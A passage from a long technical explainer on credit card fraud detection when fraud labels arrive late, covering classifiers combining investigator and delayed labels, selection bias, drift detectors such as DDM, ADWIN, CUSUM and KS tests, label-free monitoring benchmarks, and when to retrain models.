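|---|---|---|
| Delayed labels only | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| Both kinds pooled | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Investigators' labels only | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| Two classifiers, averaged | 69.7% | 65.7% |

Averaging found about 13 more frauds per 100 alerts than pooling in the first dataset and 10 more in the second. Precision varied widely from day to day, but the advantage was statistically significant in both. Using 16 models for D, one for each day of delayed labels, gave similar gains.

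Pooling did worse partly because the delayed labels far outnumbered the recent ones. In the larger dataset, 16 days of payments come to about 2.5 million, compared with 700 labels from investigators. To balance the two classes for training, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues discarded most of the genuine payments, but that still left nearly 4,900 older frauds and about 400 recent ones. Averaging gives the recent labels half the weight, no matter how few there are.

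The two kinds of label also suit different tasks. Only about 0.2% of the delayed examples are frauds, compared with half or more of the investigators' examples, because investigators check payments that already look risky. F therefore learns to separate frauds from legitimate payments that resemble them, which is what choosing the top 100 requires. It is less useful for ordinary payments, and in the 2017 journal version, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that F was by far the worst classifier at ranking a whole day's payments.

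To test the response to sudden change, the 2015 experiments joined payments from different times of year. In one such stream, fresh labels considerably reduced the loss of precision after the join but did not prevent it. The pooled classifier's precision fell from 76% in the month before the join to 39% in the month after, while the averaged pair's fell from 79% to 59%.

The journal version used more than 75 million payments and replaced the simple average with a weighted one, αP_F + (1 − α)P_D. The researchers calculated in hindsight which α from 0.1 to 0.9 would have worked best each day. The best α averaged about 0.52, and using each day's best value would have barely improved on a constant 0.5.

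They also trained an idealised classifier on correct labels for every payment from the most recent week. It did better than a classifier trained on eight days of delayed labels, both at choosing alerts and at ranking all payments. Since the main difference was the age of the data, this is fairly direct evidence that label delay reduces accuracy.

In another experiment, the researchers lengthened the delay from seven days to 15, but precision rose. They also doubled the period of investigators' labels used for training, from 15 days to 30, and they credit the additional labels for the improvement. Precision also improved when investigators could check more than 100 cards a day. A bank that cannot make cardholders report fraud sooner can therefore recover some of the lost precision by hiring more investigators.

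Both versions of the study assume a fixed delay, but a bank's real delay varies and may be months for some labels. If the delay were longer, D would be more out of date and F should probably get more weight. A bank that is unsure of its delay should try several values, as Parreira and Prati (2026) did with seven levels of delay on eleven datasets.

### How a model shapes its own training data

Investigators' labels are fresh, but they come only from payments the model ranked near the top. This causes selection bias, a systematic difference between the labelled examples and the payments the model will have to score. Gift-card frauds score low, so they raise few alerts and get few quick labels. The next version of F then has few examples from which to learn to score them higher, and the bank has to rely on the delayed labels to correct the mistake.

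A successful repair creates a similar problem. Suppose the bank's April model blocks most gift-card frauds. Blocked payments produce few labels, so by June the recent data contain many honest gift-card purchases and hardly any fraudulent ones. A model trained only on those data could go back to giving gift-card purchases low fraud scores. The bank could record every blocked payment as fraudulent, but then each honest customer blocked by mistake would push the next model towards blocking similar customers. Many labels may be missing. In one of the Mastercard datasets that Sethi and colleagues used, the issuing bank had declined about half of all transactions.

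One remedy is to choose some payments at random and check whether they were fraudulent, which means letting through a few that the model would block. Tax and colleagues mention such a control group as a source of unbiased data for setting a blocking threshold. Suppose the bank would block 1,000 payments a day, 700 of them rightly, and lets a random 1% go ahead. It gains ten labels a day and lets through about seven frauds, which cost it $560 if each is for $80. Those labels still arrive late unless an investigator calls the customers.

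Randomly auditing payments that the bank approves anyway takes investigators' time. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, ten random checks a day would find one fraud every 50 days on average. The same ten checks on alerts with 70% precision would find seven frauds a day.

In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) looked for a compromise between catching fraud and improving the model through active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples people should label. They compared strategies on 12 million real transactions, using criteria for success set by Worldline. Investigators could follow up 100 alerts a day. Some strategies used part of these checks for exploration, choosing payments whose labels might improve the model, and used the rest for the riskiest payments. Carcillo and colleagues argue that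 no working fraud department could choose every check at random, because it would find so little fraud in the short run.

Many active-learning methods explore by selecting payments the model is uncertain about, near the boundary between its two classes. Carcillo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this can miss concept drift far from the boundary, where random checks are more effective. The gift-card frauds are far from the boundary because the January model scored them as almost certainly honest.

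Carcillo and colleagues also considered a method that needs no investigator. It marks randomly chosen unlabelled payments as genuine, which is right about 998 times in 1,000 when 0.2% of payments are fraudulent. This gives the model more examples of ordinary payments but cannot reveal a new fraud.

Weighting makes random checks more informative. If the bank checks a certain kind of payment with probability p, it counts each checked payment 1/p times. Suppose investigators check every payment above some score and one in 100 below it. If they find three frauds in the lower group, the bank would estimate that the group contains about 300. The estimate is correct on average but very noisy, since investigators could easily have found one fraud or five, giving an estimate of 100 or 500. Weighting cannot help with payments that have no chance of being checked.

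Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried weighting the investigators' labels in their 2017 paper, and alert precision fell. They gave each labelled payment the weight

w = P(s = 1) / P(s = 1|x, y)

where s = 1 means that the payment has an investigator's label. The numerator is the overall chance of getting such a label, and the denominator is the chance for a payment with these features and this outcome. The likeliest frauds are also the likeliest to raise alerts, so they received the smallest weights, and the classifier became less accurate near the top of the ranking. The same method worked when the researchers instead drew the labelled payments at random from those above €500. Weighting may therefore suit a bank that wants to know how much fraud it has better than one that wants today's 100 alerts to be right.

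A bank can also model how long labels take to arrive. If 30% of fraud labels usually arrive within a day, six confirmed frauds among yesterday's payments suggest a true total of about 20. Dhama proposes an estimator that corrects for missing authorisations, missing reports, delay and wrong labels together. The first three corrections multiply. Suppose the bank authorises 90% of one kind of fraud, cardholders will eventually report 80% of those, and 30% of the reports have arrived. The bank can see 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 22%, of the frauds, so it should count each visible one about 4.6 times.

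The multiplier depends on estimated reporting rates that the bank cannot easily check. If cardholders report only 60% of the frauds, the right multiplier is 6.2. Very recent data are also noisy. If 1% of frauds are reported within an hour, a single label from that hour would stand for 100 frauds. A new kind of fraud may also have a different reporting pattern. Cardholders may take longer to notice a small gift-card purchase than an expensive laptop, and the usual multiplier would then undercount the new fraud.

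### Estimating accuracy before labels arrive

While it waits for labels, the bank needs to know whether the deployed model is failing. The labels it already has come disproportionately from alerts, so accuracy on those labels alone may not reflect performance on all payments. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) provisionally include unlabelled payments in the evaluation, using the model's own probabilities. A payment with a 5% probability of fraud counts as 0.05 of a fraud and 0.95 of a genuine payment until its label arrives.

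This works if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the payments scored at 5% are fraudulent. The probabilities for the March gift-card purchases were not. The model gave each of the 10,500 purchases a 0.2% probability of fraud, so the provisional count would be 21 frauds when the true number was 520. Prati and de Faria show that the bias of their estimate depends on the calibration error. In their experiments, which included four real datasets, the correction for delay recovered recall in some of the real settings but only partly corrected precision and several other measures.

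Sethi and colleagues train a second model to predict the deployed model's errors. In their method, PRODEM, they train the deployed model on data from one period and the second model on the deployed model's mistakes in a later period, once the labels for that period have arrived. The second model can then estimate the error rate on recent payments that have no labels yet. It is a neural network, and it can be more complex than the deployed model because it does not have to score payments within the time limits of a live transaction.

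PRODEM uses the predicted errors to estimate how much fraud, by value, the deployed model catches and how many false alarms it raises. With the typical settings, it signals degradation if the share of fraud value caught falls below 75% of its baseline or if false alarms exceed 125% of their baseline. On two private datasets from a payment network, Sethi and colleagues report that PRODEM detected degradation significantly better than statistical comparisons of the data and recent drift detectors. It was also better at detecting a rise in false alarms, which matters because months can pass before a bank realises it is turning away honest customers.

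Other researchers cannot repeat the tests on the same data. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, adds that PRODEM's monthly estimates are too coarse for decisions that a fraud team makes daily or weekly. The published formula for the share of fraud value caught is also difficult to apply in live use, because its denominator uses the true fraud labels. The bank is still waiting for those labels, so it would have to substitute an estimate.

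A more basic limitation is that the second model learns only from mistakes that already have labels. It may recognise a new payment that resembles an old mistake. But scoring gift-card purchases low was not a mistake in January, so the second model would have little basis for flagging them in March. It would need labelled examples of the new fraud, which would take just as long to arrive as they do for the deployed model.

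## Detecting drift with and without labels

Since PRODEM is likely to miss a new kind of fraud, the bank also needs a more general way to notice when the deployed model is getting worse. A monitor that uses labels counts the model's mistakes, which comes close to measuring concept drift, but it has to wait for the labels. A monitor without labels can compare today's payments with January's within minutes, but it measures input drift, so somebody has to check whether that drift has made the model perform worse.

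### Three detectors that use labels

The bank can go through its confirmed frauds in the order the labels arrive, writing a 1 for each fraud the model missed and a 0 for each one it caught. At a recall of 80%, about one entry in five is a 1. DDM, ADWIN and CUSUM are methods for deciding when the 1s have become too frequent.

The bank could record errors on all payments instead, but the overall error rate depends on how much fraud there is. A model that misses 20% of frauds and wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine payments makes about 140 errors per 100,000 payments when 0.2% of payments are fraudulent. It makes about 300 when 1% are fraudulent, though it is no worse at recognising either class. Prati and de Faria point out that such a change can set off DDM and ADWIN. They monitor recall and specificity separately, and in their experiments this caused no excess false alarms when only the mix of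 classes changed. But a short period may contain no fraud. Recall is then 0/0, and software that fills in 0 or 1 puts an artificial jump on the chart.

DDM, the Drift Detection Method, compares the current error rate with the best level so far. After i entries, let p be the share that are 1s. Its standard deviation is

s = √(p(1 − p)/i)

DDM stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when p + s was lowest. In the experiments in *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams*, by Alencar, Cassales and colleagues, DDM gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and an alarm when p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min. The bank can start saving examples at the warning and retrain on them if the alarm follows.

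If the model has missed 80 of the first 400 confirmed frauds, p is 0.20, s is 0.02 and the alarm level is 0.26. If the model then starts to miss a steady 30% of frauds, the warning comes after about 110 more frauds and the alarm after about 310. With a history of 4,000 frauds instead of 400, the alarm would take about 600 more frauds, because p is an average over everything since the detector started and a longer history makes it rise more slowly.

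ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids this by dropping old entries. It keeps a window of entries that grows while nothing changes. As new entries arrive, it tries different ways of cutting the window into an older part with n₀ entries and a newer part with n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than ε, it signals a change and discards the older part. The bound is

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

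The setting δ limits the chance of a false alarm. The formula for ε comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample's average is likely to be from the true average. Both parts must be long for ε to be small. With δ at 0.002, the value Alencar and colleagues used, and 10,000 frauds in the older part, a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 30% exceeds ε once the newer part holds about 920 frauds. With only 1,000 frauds in the older part, the newer part needs about 4,200. The bound is conservative because it assumes nothing about how variable the entries are, and a tighter version uses their variance.

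CUSUM, for cumulative sum, keeps a running total g of the evidence for a change. The total starts at zero, and each entry e, which is 0 or 1, updates it:

new g = max(0, old g + e − k)

The bank raises an alarm when the total g exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k should lie between the old miss rate and the higher rate the bank wants to detect. With k at 0.25, each missed fraud adds 0.75 to the total and each caught fraud subtracts 0.25. While the model misses 20% of frauds, these changes average −0.05 per fraud and the total stays near zero. When it misses 30%, the total climbs by an average of 0.05 per fraud. Since the total cannot go below zero, a long good period doesn't hide a later decline.

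### How quickly an alarm can come

Lowering h brings the alarm forward but causes more false alarms. The mathematician Gary Lorden showed in 1971 how good this trade can get. If false alarms are rare, the best achievable delay, in the worst case, is roughly

delay ≈ ln(T) / D

Here T is the average number of entries between false alarms. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new behaviour and the old, which measures how much evidence of the change an average entry carries. If recall falls from 80% to 70%, the miss rate rises from 20% to 30%, and

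D = 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.8) = 0.0282

A variant of CUSUM shows where the formula comes from. Instead of e − k, each entry adds the logarithm of the ratio of its probability at the new miss rate to its probability at the old one. A missed fraud adds ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.405, and a caught fraud adds ln(0.7/0.8), or −0.134. After the change, the total rises by an average of D, or 0.0282, per fraud. A threshold of ln(T) keeps false alarms at least T entries apart on average. If the bank accepts one false alarm per 10,000 confirmed frauds, the threshold is 9.21, and the total needs 9.21/0.0282, or about 330 confirmed frauds, to reach it.

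How many days that takes depends on the bank's size. The larger dataset in the study of separate classifiers had about 304 frauds a day, which can serve as the figure for a large bank. Suppose a small bank confirms five a day.

| Fall in recall | D | Confirmed frauds needed | Small bank | Large bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 75% | 0.0074 | 1,250 | 250 days | 4 days |
| 80% to 70% | 0.0282 | 330 | 65 days | 1 day |
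| 80% to 60% | 0.1046 | 88 | 18 days | 7 hours |

The label delay adds to these waits, so with a seven-day delay, the middle row becomes 72 days and 8 days. Detecting a fall in recall half as large takes nearly four times as long. Reducing false alarms lengthens the wait much less, because the wait grows only with the logarithm of T. Allowing one false alarm per 100,000 frauds instead of one per 10,000 raises the middle row from about 330 frauds to about 410.

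The same setting, one false alarm per 10,000 frauds, would mean one a month at the large bank and one every five and a half years at the small one. The small bank could reasonably accept one a year, but that would cut its wait only from 65 days to 53, so its main problem is having too little fraud to learn from. It might do better to share labels with other banks, much as Drexler proposes for self-driving cars.

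These figures are optimistic in some ways. The formula assumes the bank knows both miss rates in advance, but a CUSUM tuned for a fall in recall to 70% detects a fall to 75% more slowly than one tuned for 75%. The formula also treats each fraud as independent, but thieves often use the same stolen card several times, so misses come in clusters that can look like a change in recall.

A fall in overall recall can also be a poor signal of a new fraud. The gift-card scheme adds about 17 frauds a day. If the model misses all of them at the large bank, recall falls only from 80% to about 76%, and the formula gives a delay of more than five days after labels start arriving. Counting gift-card frauds separately makes the scheme far more obvious, because they jump from fewer than one a day to about 17. But watching 1,000 such categories creates 1,000 chances of a false alarm. To keep the total number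 of false alarms the same, the bank has to raise T a thousandfold in each category, which raises ln(T) from 9.2 to 16.1. That multiplies the delay in a category by 1.75, a modest drawback when the new fraud is concentrated in one of them.

All three detectors get much worse when most labels are missing. Alencar and colleagues generated seven artificial data streams of 100,000 examples, each with four abrupt changes, and removed 99% of the labels. In a typical run, ADWIN found all four changes on two of the streams and at most one on each of the others. DDM did better on one stream but found no changes on three. A Wilcoxon rank-sum test with a window of ten results found every change, but only by raising alarms almost constantly, more than 1,000 on some streams.

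Late labels harmed detection less. When Alencar and colleagues kept every label but delivered it 10,000 examples late, most detectors still found the changes. But the old model keeps making mistakes in the meantime. In one example using ADWIN and a classifier that was reset after each alarm, label delay reduced accuracy from 81% to 66%.

### Comparing inputs instead of mistakes

A label-free monitor needs two samples of inputs, such as January's payments and this week's, and a way to decide whether they could have come from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes three standard methods.

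The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test looks at one feature at a time. For any amount a, let F_old(a) be the share of January's payments that were no larger than a, and let F_new(a) be the same share for this week's. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

Z = max over a of |F_old(a) − F_new(a)|

If 60% of January's payments were under $50 and 70% of this week's are, Z is at least 0.1. With 1,000 payments in each sample, a gap larger than about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level, so this one would raise an alarm. A bank that tests many features has to guard against chance results. One simple safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 50 features, the level for each test drops from 5% to 0.1%.

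Since the KS test takes features separately, it can miss a change in how they go together. Suppose small purchases used to come from old devices and large ones from new devices, and the pattern reverses. The distribution of amounts and the distribution of device ages might both stay the same. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can pick this up because it compares whole payments. It uses a similarity score for two payments a and b, commonly

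k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ)

The score is 1 for identical payments and approaches 0 for very different ones, and σ sets how quickly it falls. The bank computes the average similarity within each sample and between the two:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If both samples come from the same distribution, payments are about as similar across samples as within them, and the result is close to zero. To see how far from zero the result could be by chance, the bank shuffles the payments between the two samples many times and recalculates the result each time. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size, so MMD requires a lot of computation for large samples.

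The third method is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. The bank labels January's payments 0 and this week's 1, trains on half of each sample, and tests on the other half. If the classifier is right significantly more than 50% of the time, the inputs have changed. The bank can assign these labels automatically because it knows the date of every payment. The classifier also scores each payment, so the bank can see which ones are most typical of the new data.

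A different approach estimates the deployed model's accuracy from its own confidence, much as Prati and de Faria do for payments still waiting for labels. Like their method, it depends on calibration. Solozobov notes that concept drift damages calibration, so the estimate is typically too high when the bank most needs it to be right.

Monitoring inputs also involves a trade-off between speed and false alarms. A bank that runs a test every morning at the 5% level will get a false alarm every 20 days on average if nothing changes. Some newer statistical methods keep their guarantees on false alarms however often an operator checks, but they still cannot reliably detect a small change from a small sample.

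### Benchmarks of label-free detectors

*Failing Loudly* is an early systematic comparison of detection methods, made when good practice for images and other data with many dimensions was still unsettled. Rabanser and colleagues took two standard image sets, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs, and altered the test images. They added noise, rotated or shifted images, removed examples of one class, or inserted adversarial images, which carry small changes designed to fool a classifier. They varied the strength of most changes and altered 10%, 50% or all of the data. The table shows the share of cases in which each method detected the change.

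| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the outputs of an image classifier | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method applied KS tests to the class probabilities from an ordinary image classifier, so an operator could use an existing model as a drift monitor. The classifier trained to tell old data from new needed more examples because it had to learn the difference before it could detect drift.

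Small or partial changes were much harder to detect. When only 10% of the images had changed, the best method detected the change 25% of the time when given 100 images and 66% of the time when given 10,000. At the large bank, 500 gift-card frauds in a month would be about 0.01% of all payments, a far smaller share than the 10% in that test.

In *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) used real data streams instead of altered images. They found 61 publications on detectors that need no labels, but only ten described a suitable detector in enough detail to reproduce. They tested seven of these on eleven streams. Only one stream had both exact start times for its abrupt changes and stable periods in which to count false alarms. That stream, from a trap that recorded insects' wing beats, had 52,848 examples and five abrupt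 changes, each caused by a change in temperature.

For each detector, the table shows the setting that scored best overall on this stream. Times are in numbers of examples.

| Detector | What it compares | Time to detection | Time between false alarms | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | How well a classifier tells old from new | 92 | 20,664 | 60% |
| SPLL | How likely new data are under a model of the old | 133 | 5,185 | 20% |
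| BNDM | Each feature, with a statistical test | 146 | 4,927 | 0% |
| IBDD | Squared differences between old and new | 211 | 2,451 | 40% |
| CSDDM | Data within clusters | 220 | 2,328 | 0% |
| UDetect | The average spread of the features | 248 | 1,446 | 20% |
| OCDD | The share of outliers | 340 | 3,348 | 20% |

The overall score is the time between false alarms divided by the time to detection, multiplied by the share of changes detected. D3 had the highest score by a wide margin, although it missed three of the five changes. BNDM caught all five, but it raised one false alarm per 4,927 examples, and at that rate false alarms would outnumber real changes about two to one. A bank that can check an alarm with little effort might prefer BNDM, and one that retrains automatically after each alarm might prefer D3.

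These results overstate how well the detectors work in practice, because Lukats and colleagues tried many settings on the stream and reported the best. An operator who doesn't know when the changes happened can't choose settings this way. With poor settings, some detectors never raised an alarm, and others raised one at fixed intervals regardless of the data.

For the other ten streams, Lukats and colleagues had to judge detectors indirectly, by restarting a classifier after each alarm and measuring its accuracy. Accuracy generally rose with the number of alarms up to a point, so a detector could score well just by raising many. They also divided the gain in accuracy by the number of alarms, but this favoured detectors that raised few. A bank can therefore use the benchmark to find reasonable detectors to try, but not to rank them reliably.

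### Drift that leaves the inputs unchanged

Every label-free method fails if the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same. Suppose gift-card purchases come in equal numbers from new devices and from devices the customer has used before.

| Month | New devices: purchases | New devices: fraudulent | Known devices: purchases | Known devices: fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5,000 | 2% | 5,000 | 10% |
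| March | 5,000 | 10% | 5,000 | 2% |

P(x) is the same in January and March, but P(y|x) has flipped. A model fitted to January's payments now flags the wrong customers. A label-free test uses only x, so it is exactly as likely to raise an alarm in March as it was in January, when nothing was wrong. More data or a more sophisticated label-free test cannot change this. Monitoring the model's scores or confidence doesn't help either, because a fixed model calculates both from x. The total number of frauds is also the same, 600 a month, so detecting the change requires labels matched to devices.

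Solozobov changed only the labels in a dataset of 1.37 million consumer loans made over 11 years, and four monitors of features and scores showed a difference of exactly zero in every period. The monitors don't use labels, so this result was guaranteed and is more a check on the software than a discovery. In a companion study of about 590,000 card transactions, Solozobov found that a combination of monitors detected every simulated change in the inputs but missed concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. Lukats and colleagues ran into the same limit when they looked for artificial data to test their detectors. Most standard generators create drift by changing only the rule for the labels, so their data is useless for testing detectors that don't use labels.

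An exact flip is an extreme case, and most new fraud presumably changes the inputs at least a little. The original gift-card scheme raised purchases from new devices from 10,000 to 10,500 a month. If purchases arrived independently at a steady rate, chance alone would move the monthly figure by only about 100 either way, and a rise of 500 would stand out. But the rate of purchases varies, which makes the rise harder to detect.

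### Alarms about harmless drift

Honest customers change their behaviour every week. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* measured this with old-versus-new classifiers on Belgian card payments made in shops over 92 days in 2015. For each pair of days, the study trained a classifier on 20,000 payments from each day and tested whether it could tell which day other payments came from. The days fell into four groups that matched the calendar almost perfectly: working days, Saturdays with most Fridays, Sundays with public holidays, and school holidays. An alarm sensitive enough to catch a 5% rise in one kind of purchase may well go off every weekend. The bank can choose to compare Saturdays only with earlier Saturdays, but it then has less data and still has to deal with holidays and sales.

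Large samples make the problem worse. With a million payments in each sample, a gap of 0.2 percentage points is significant on the KS test, though a gap that small may make no difference to the model. Solozobov cites a study by Eck and colleagues (2022) of supply-chain models in use, in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

Rabanser and colleagues found harmless changes too. In one experiment, the old images showed objects from the front half of a full rotation and the new ones from the back half. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. They also found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits, which researchers had assumed were alike. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, but this made no real difference to accuracy.

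A false alarm of this kind makes staff less likely to act on the next one. If it triggers retraining, it also costs money for almost no gain in accuracy, as in Oda's experiment.

Financial firms often avoid such alarms by ignoring small changes. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which sorts payments into groups and adds up, over all groups,

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

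By a common rule of thumb, a PSI above 0.2 signals a significant shift. Suppose gift-card purchases from new devices grow from 0.20% to 0.21% of all payments, roughly as they would at the large bank. This adds about 0.000005 to the PSI. An alert set at 0.2 will rarely go off, but it will also miss the gift-card fraud.

Newer methods try to raise an alarm only when drift does harm. Solozobov describes one, published by Amoukou and colleagues in 2024, that trains a separate model to estimate the deployed model's errors, much as PRODEM does, and checks whether the estimate rises. That should prevent alarms over harmless weekend changes in the data, though the method probably shares PRODEM's weakness with new kinds of fraud.

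### Attackers who imitate normal inputs

When fraudsters make their purchases look like everybody else's, they get past the deployed model and also reduce the input drift that a label-free monitor could detect. A few hundred fraudulent purchases among millions barely affect the input distribution P(x), so fraudsters only have to avoid concentrating on one merchant, amount or type of device.

*Failing Loudly* offers no protection against this. Its best method reduces each image to a few numbers and tests those. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that someone could easily construct a change in the inputs that leaves those numbers the same. They guessed that this would rarely happen by accident, and they did not propose the method as a defence against worst-case attacks. The method did detect adversarial images in 83% of cases with 1,000 images, but people usually make such images to fool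 only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the drift test can try to fool it too.

A thief who imitates a normal customer by using an old device, shopping at normal hours and keeping purchases small will steal less per card. He also still needs to turn the card into money, which may leave a trace in some feature the bank could collect. A label-free monitor might therefore limit the scale of a fraud even if it never raises an alarm. Attackers could instead make many odd but legitimate payments, so that the bank raises its threshold or stops investigating alarms.

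### Using alarms to choose which payments to label

The best argument for label-free alarms is that they can help a bank choose which payments to check. After an alarm, the bank can get labels for those payments now instead of waiting for complaints. It doesn't have to retrain the model or even believe that the model is failing.

Rabanser and colleagues tested a procedure of this kind. After an alarm, they took the examples that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently judged to be new, obtained correct labels for them, and measured the deployed model's accuracy on those examples. Low accuracy meant the change was harmful. In their experiments, this separated harmful changes from harmless ones and required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the sample, though they concede that having someone to supply correct labels on demand is a strong assumption.

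A bank has such people, within limits. Suppose an alarm points to gift-card purchases from new devices, and investigators call 50 of the customers. If 0.2% of these purchases are fraudulent, as the model estimates, the chance of finding two or more frauds is below 0.5%. If the true rate is 5%, it is about 70%. An afternoon of calls can give fairly strong evidence that would otherwise take a week or more, and the bank can add the confirmed frauds directly to the next training set.

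The procedure works well when fraudsters move to a previously rare kind of payment, because those payments are easy to tell from the old ones, but it works badly when they imitate honest customers. Gift-card purchases rose by only 5%, so an old-versus-new classifier would probably rank Easter shopping above them, and investigators would call honest people instead. In the exact flip between new and known devices, the classifier would have no difference in the inputs to detect. Random checks can uncover even that kind of change because they don't depend on such differences. A bank that worries about imitation therefore has to pay for some random checks even when no monitor has raised an alarm.

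## When to retrain, and how much accuracy it restores

Once the bank knows that the deployed model is missing gift-card fraud, it has to decide whether retraining is worthwhile. Retraining takes computing power and staff time, and any release can introduce new mistakes. If the bank waits, it keeps losing money to the old model's extra mistakes.

About 17 gift-card frauds a day at $80 each come to $1,360. Suppose retraining costs $2,000 and the new model would catch 80% of these frauds, saving $1,088 a day. The bank has to decide whether to retrain without knowing how long the fraudsters will keep using the trick. Retraining pays for itself if they continue for two days after the release, but loses money if they stop after one.

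The decision is easier when a model decays steadily, as it might if shopping habits change slowly. Suppose the daily loss from mistakes grows by g dollars for each day since the last retraining, and each retraining costs c dollars. If the bank retrains every P days, its average cost per day is

c/P + gP/2

This is lowest when P = √(2c/g). With c at $2,000 and g at $40, the best interval is 10 days, and the average cost is $400 a day. Retraining every 5 days or every 20 days costs $500 a day, only 25% more, so rough estimates of c and g are good enough. Daily retraining would cost just over $2,000 a day.

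### Forecasting the cost of waiting

Real models rarely decay so evenly. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, forecast future accuracy from past results instead. They divide time into periods, and in each one the operator either retrains or keeps the current model. The total cost over T periods is

eN × [α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in the T periods)], with α = c/(eN)

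Here e is the cost of one mistake, N is the number of predictions per period, and α is the rise in the error rate that would cost as much over one period as one retraining. For a bank that scores 160,000 payments a day and loses $80 per mistake, a $2,000 retraining gives an α of about 0.00016, or 25 extra mistakes in one day. A firm with the same costs that makes 100 predictions a day has an α of 0.25. Retraining would have to cut its error rate by 25 percentage points for a day, or by 2.5 points for ten days, to recover the cost.

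The method, UPF, predicts the error rate that a model trained in period i would have in period j, even if nobody has trained that model yet. It uses linear regression on i, j, the gap between them and some summary statistics of the drift, and refits the regression whenever new results come in. Regol and colleagues chose a simple forecaster because operators rarely have more than 10 to 20 past models and datasets to fit it on.

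Each forecast is a probability distribution, so UPF can account for uncertainty in its predictions. It adds up the predicted costs of the remaining periods for retraining now and for keeping the model, then picks the option with the lower 95th percentile, the total that the option has only a 5% chance of exceeding. Suppose keeping the model has a median cost of 2.0 and a 95th percentile of 3.0, while retraining has a median of 2.1 and a 95th percentile of about 2.5. UPF would retrain, even though retraining has the higher median cost. Using the 95th percentile instead of the median reduced costs on five of six datasets, by between 0.3% and 4.2%.

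Regol and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the number of retrainings worth doing, T − √(α/L), where T is the number of periods and L is the largest difference in error rate, on the same data, between models trained in consecutive periods. With 12 periods, an α of 0.25 and an L of 0.0025, the limit is two. The limit is loose, since on one dataset it ruled out retraining only when α was above 0.96, while an operator who knew the future would have stopped retraining at an α of about 0.5.

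They compared UPF with three drift detectors, including ADWIN, and with three versions of CARA, an earlier method that also weighs costs. They used two artificial datasets and five real ones, which covered electricity prices, flight delays, Yelp reviews, video game critiques and wildlife photographs. Over a range of retraining costs, UPF had the lowest total cost on six of the seven datasets. CARA did slightly better on flight delays, although the paper's abstract claims that UPF consistently outperformed the alternatives on all seven. UPF's lead over the next best method was 18% on the wildlife photographs but less than 0.1% on the Yelp reviews. The Yelp task is the closest to fraud detection, because the model has to pick out illegitimate reviews.

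The results for electricity prices show how the methods responded to a change in the cost of retraining. Costs are in units of eN.

| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPF | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| ADWIN, 5% significance level | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| CARA, standard version | 0.33 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
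| CARA, fixed schedule | 1.0 | 2.54 | 1.0 | 3.34 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

ADWIN retrained equally often in both cases because it cannot use α. UPF adjusted how often it retrained, but when the retraining cost was low, it still retrained less than half as often as the best schedule. On the dataset that Regol and colleagues tested, only a large error in the estimate of α raised UPF's total cost by more than 1%.

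UPF works only if past performance predicts future performance. The bank's records may show how quickly its models usually lose accuracy, but they are little help in predicting when fraudsters will find a new trick. UPF also needs labels for each past period, and the bank lacks them for the most recent periods.

### Schedules compared with alarms

Most operators use something simpler, such as a fixed schedule or an alarm. Dasari compared these policies in 3,933 simulated runs, including some that produced the earlier results on slow releases. Periodic retraining followed a fixed schedule, error-triggered retraining started when the error rate over a recent window exceeded a threshold, and ADWIN-triggered retraining started when ADWIN detected a change in the errors. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times per stream, and each retraining fitted a fresh model to recent examples.

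The artificial streams had 10,000 examples, and the labelling rule started to change halfway through. Streams of 50,000 examples came from LUFlow, a collection of benign and malicious network traffic, and from LendingClub, a record of loans that borrowers repaid or defaulted on. The table gives the average accuracy after the change for a model that stayed frozen between retrainings.

| Policy | Artificial data | Network intrusion | Loan default |
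|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 65.8% | 84.4% | 70.4% |
| Error-triggered | 61.1% | 75.8% | 66.7% |
| ADWIN-triggered | 58.1% | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| Never retrain | 50.5% | 28.7% | 48.9% |

Periodic retraining beat never retraining by 15 to 56 percentage points of accuracy. The largest gain is probably a poor guide to real network attacks. The model that was never retrained scored 28.7% in that case, which is worse than tossing a coin, and Dasari had added artificial rule changes to the real streams, which may have reversed many of the correct answers.

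On the artificial data, the best policy depended on the kind of change:

| Policy | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
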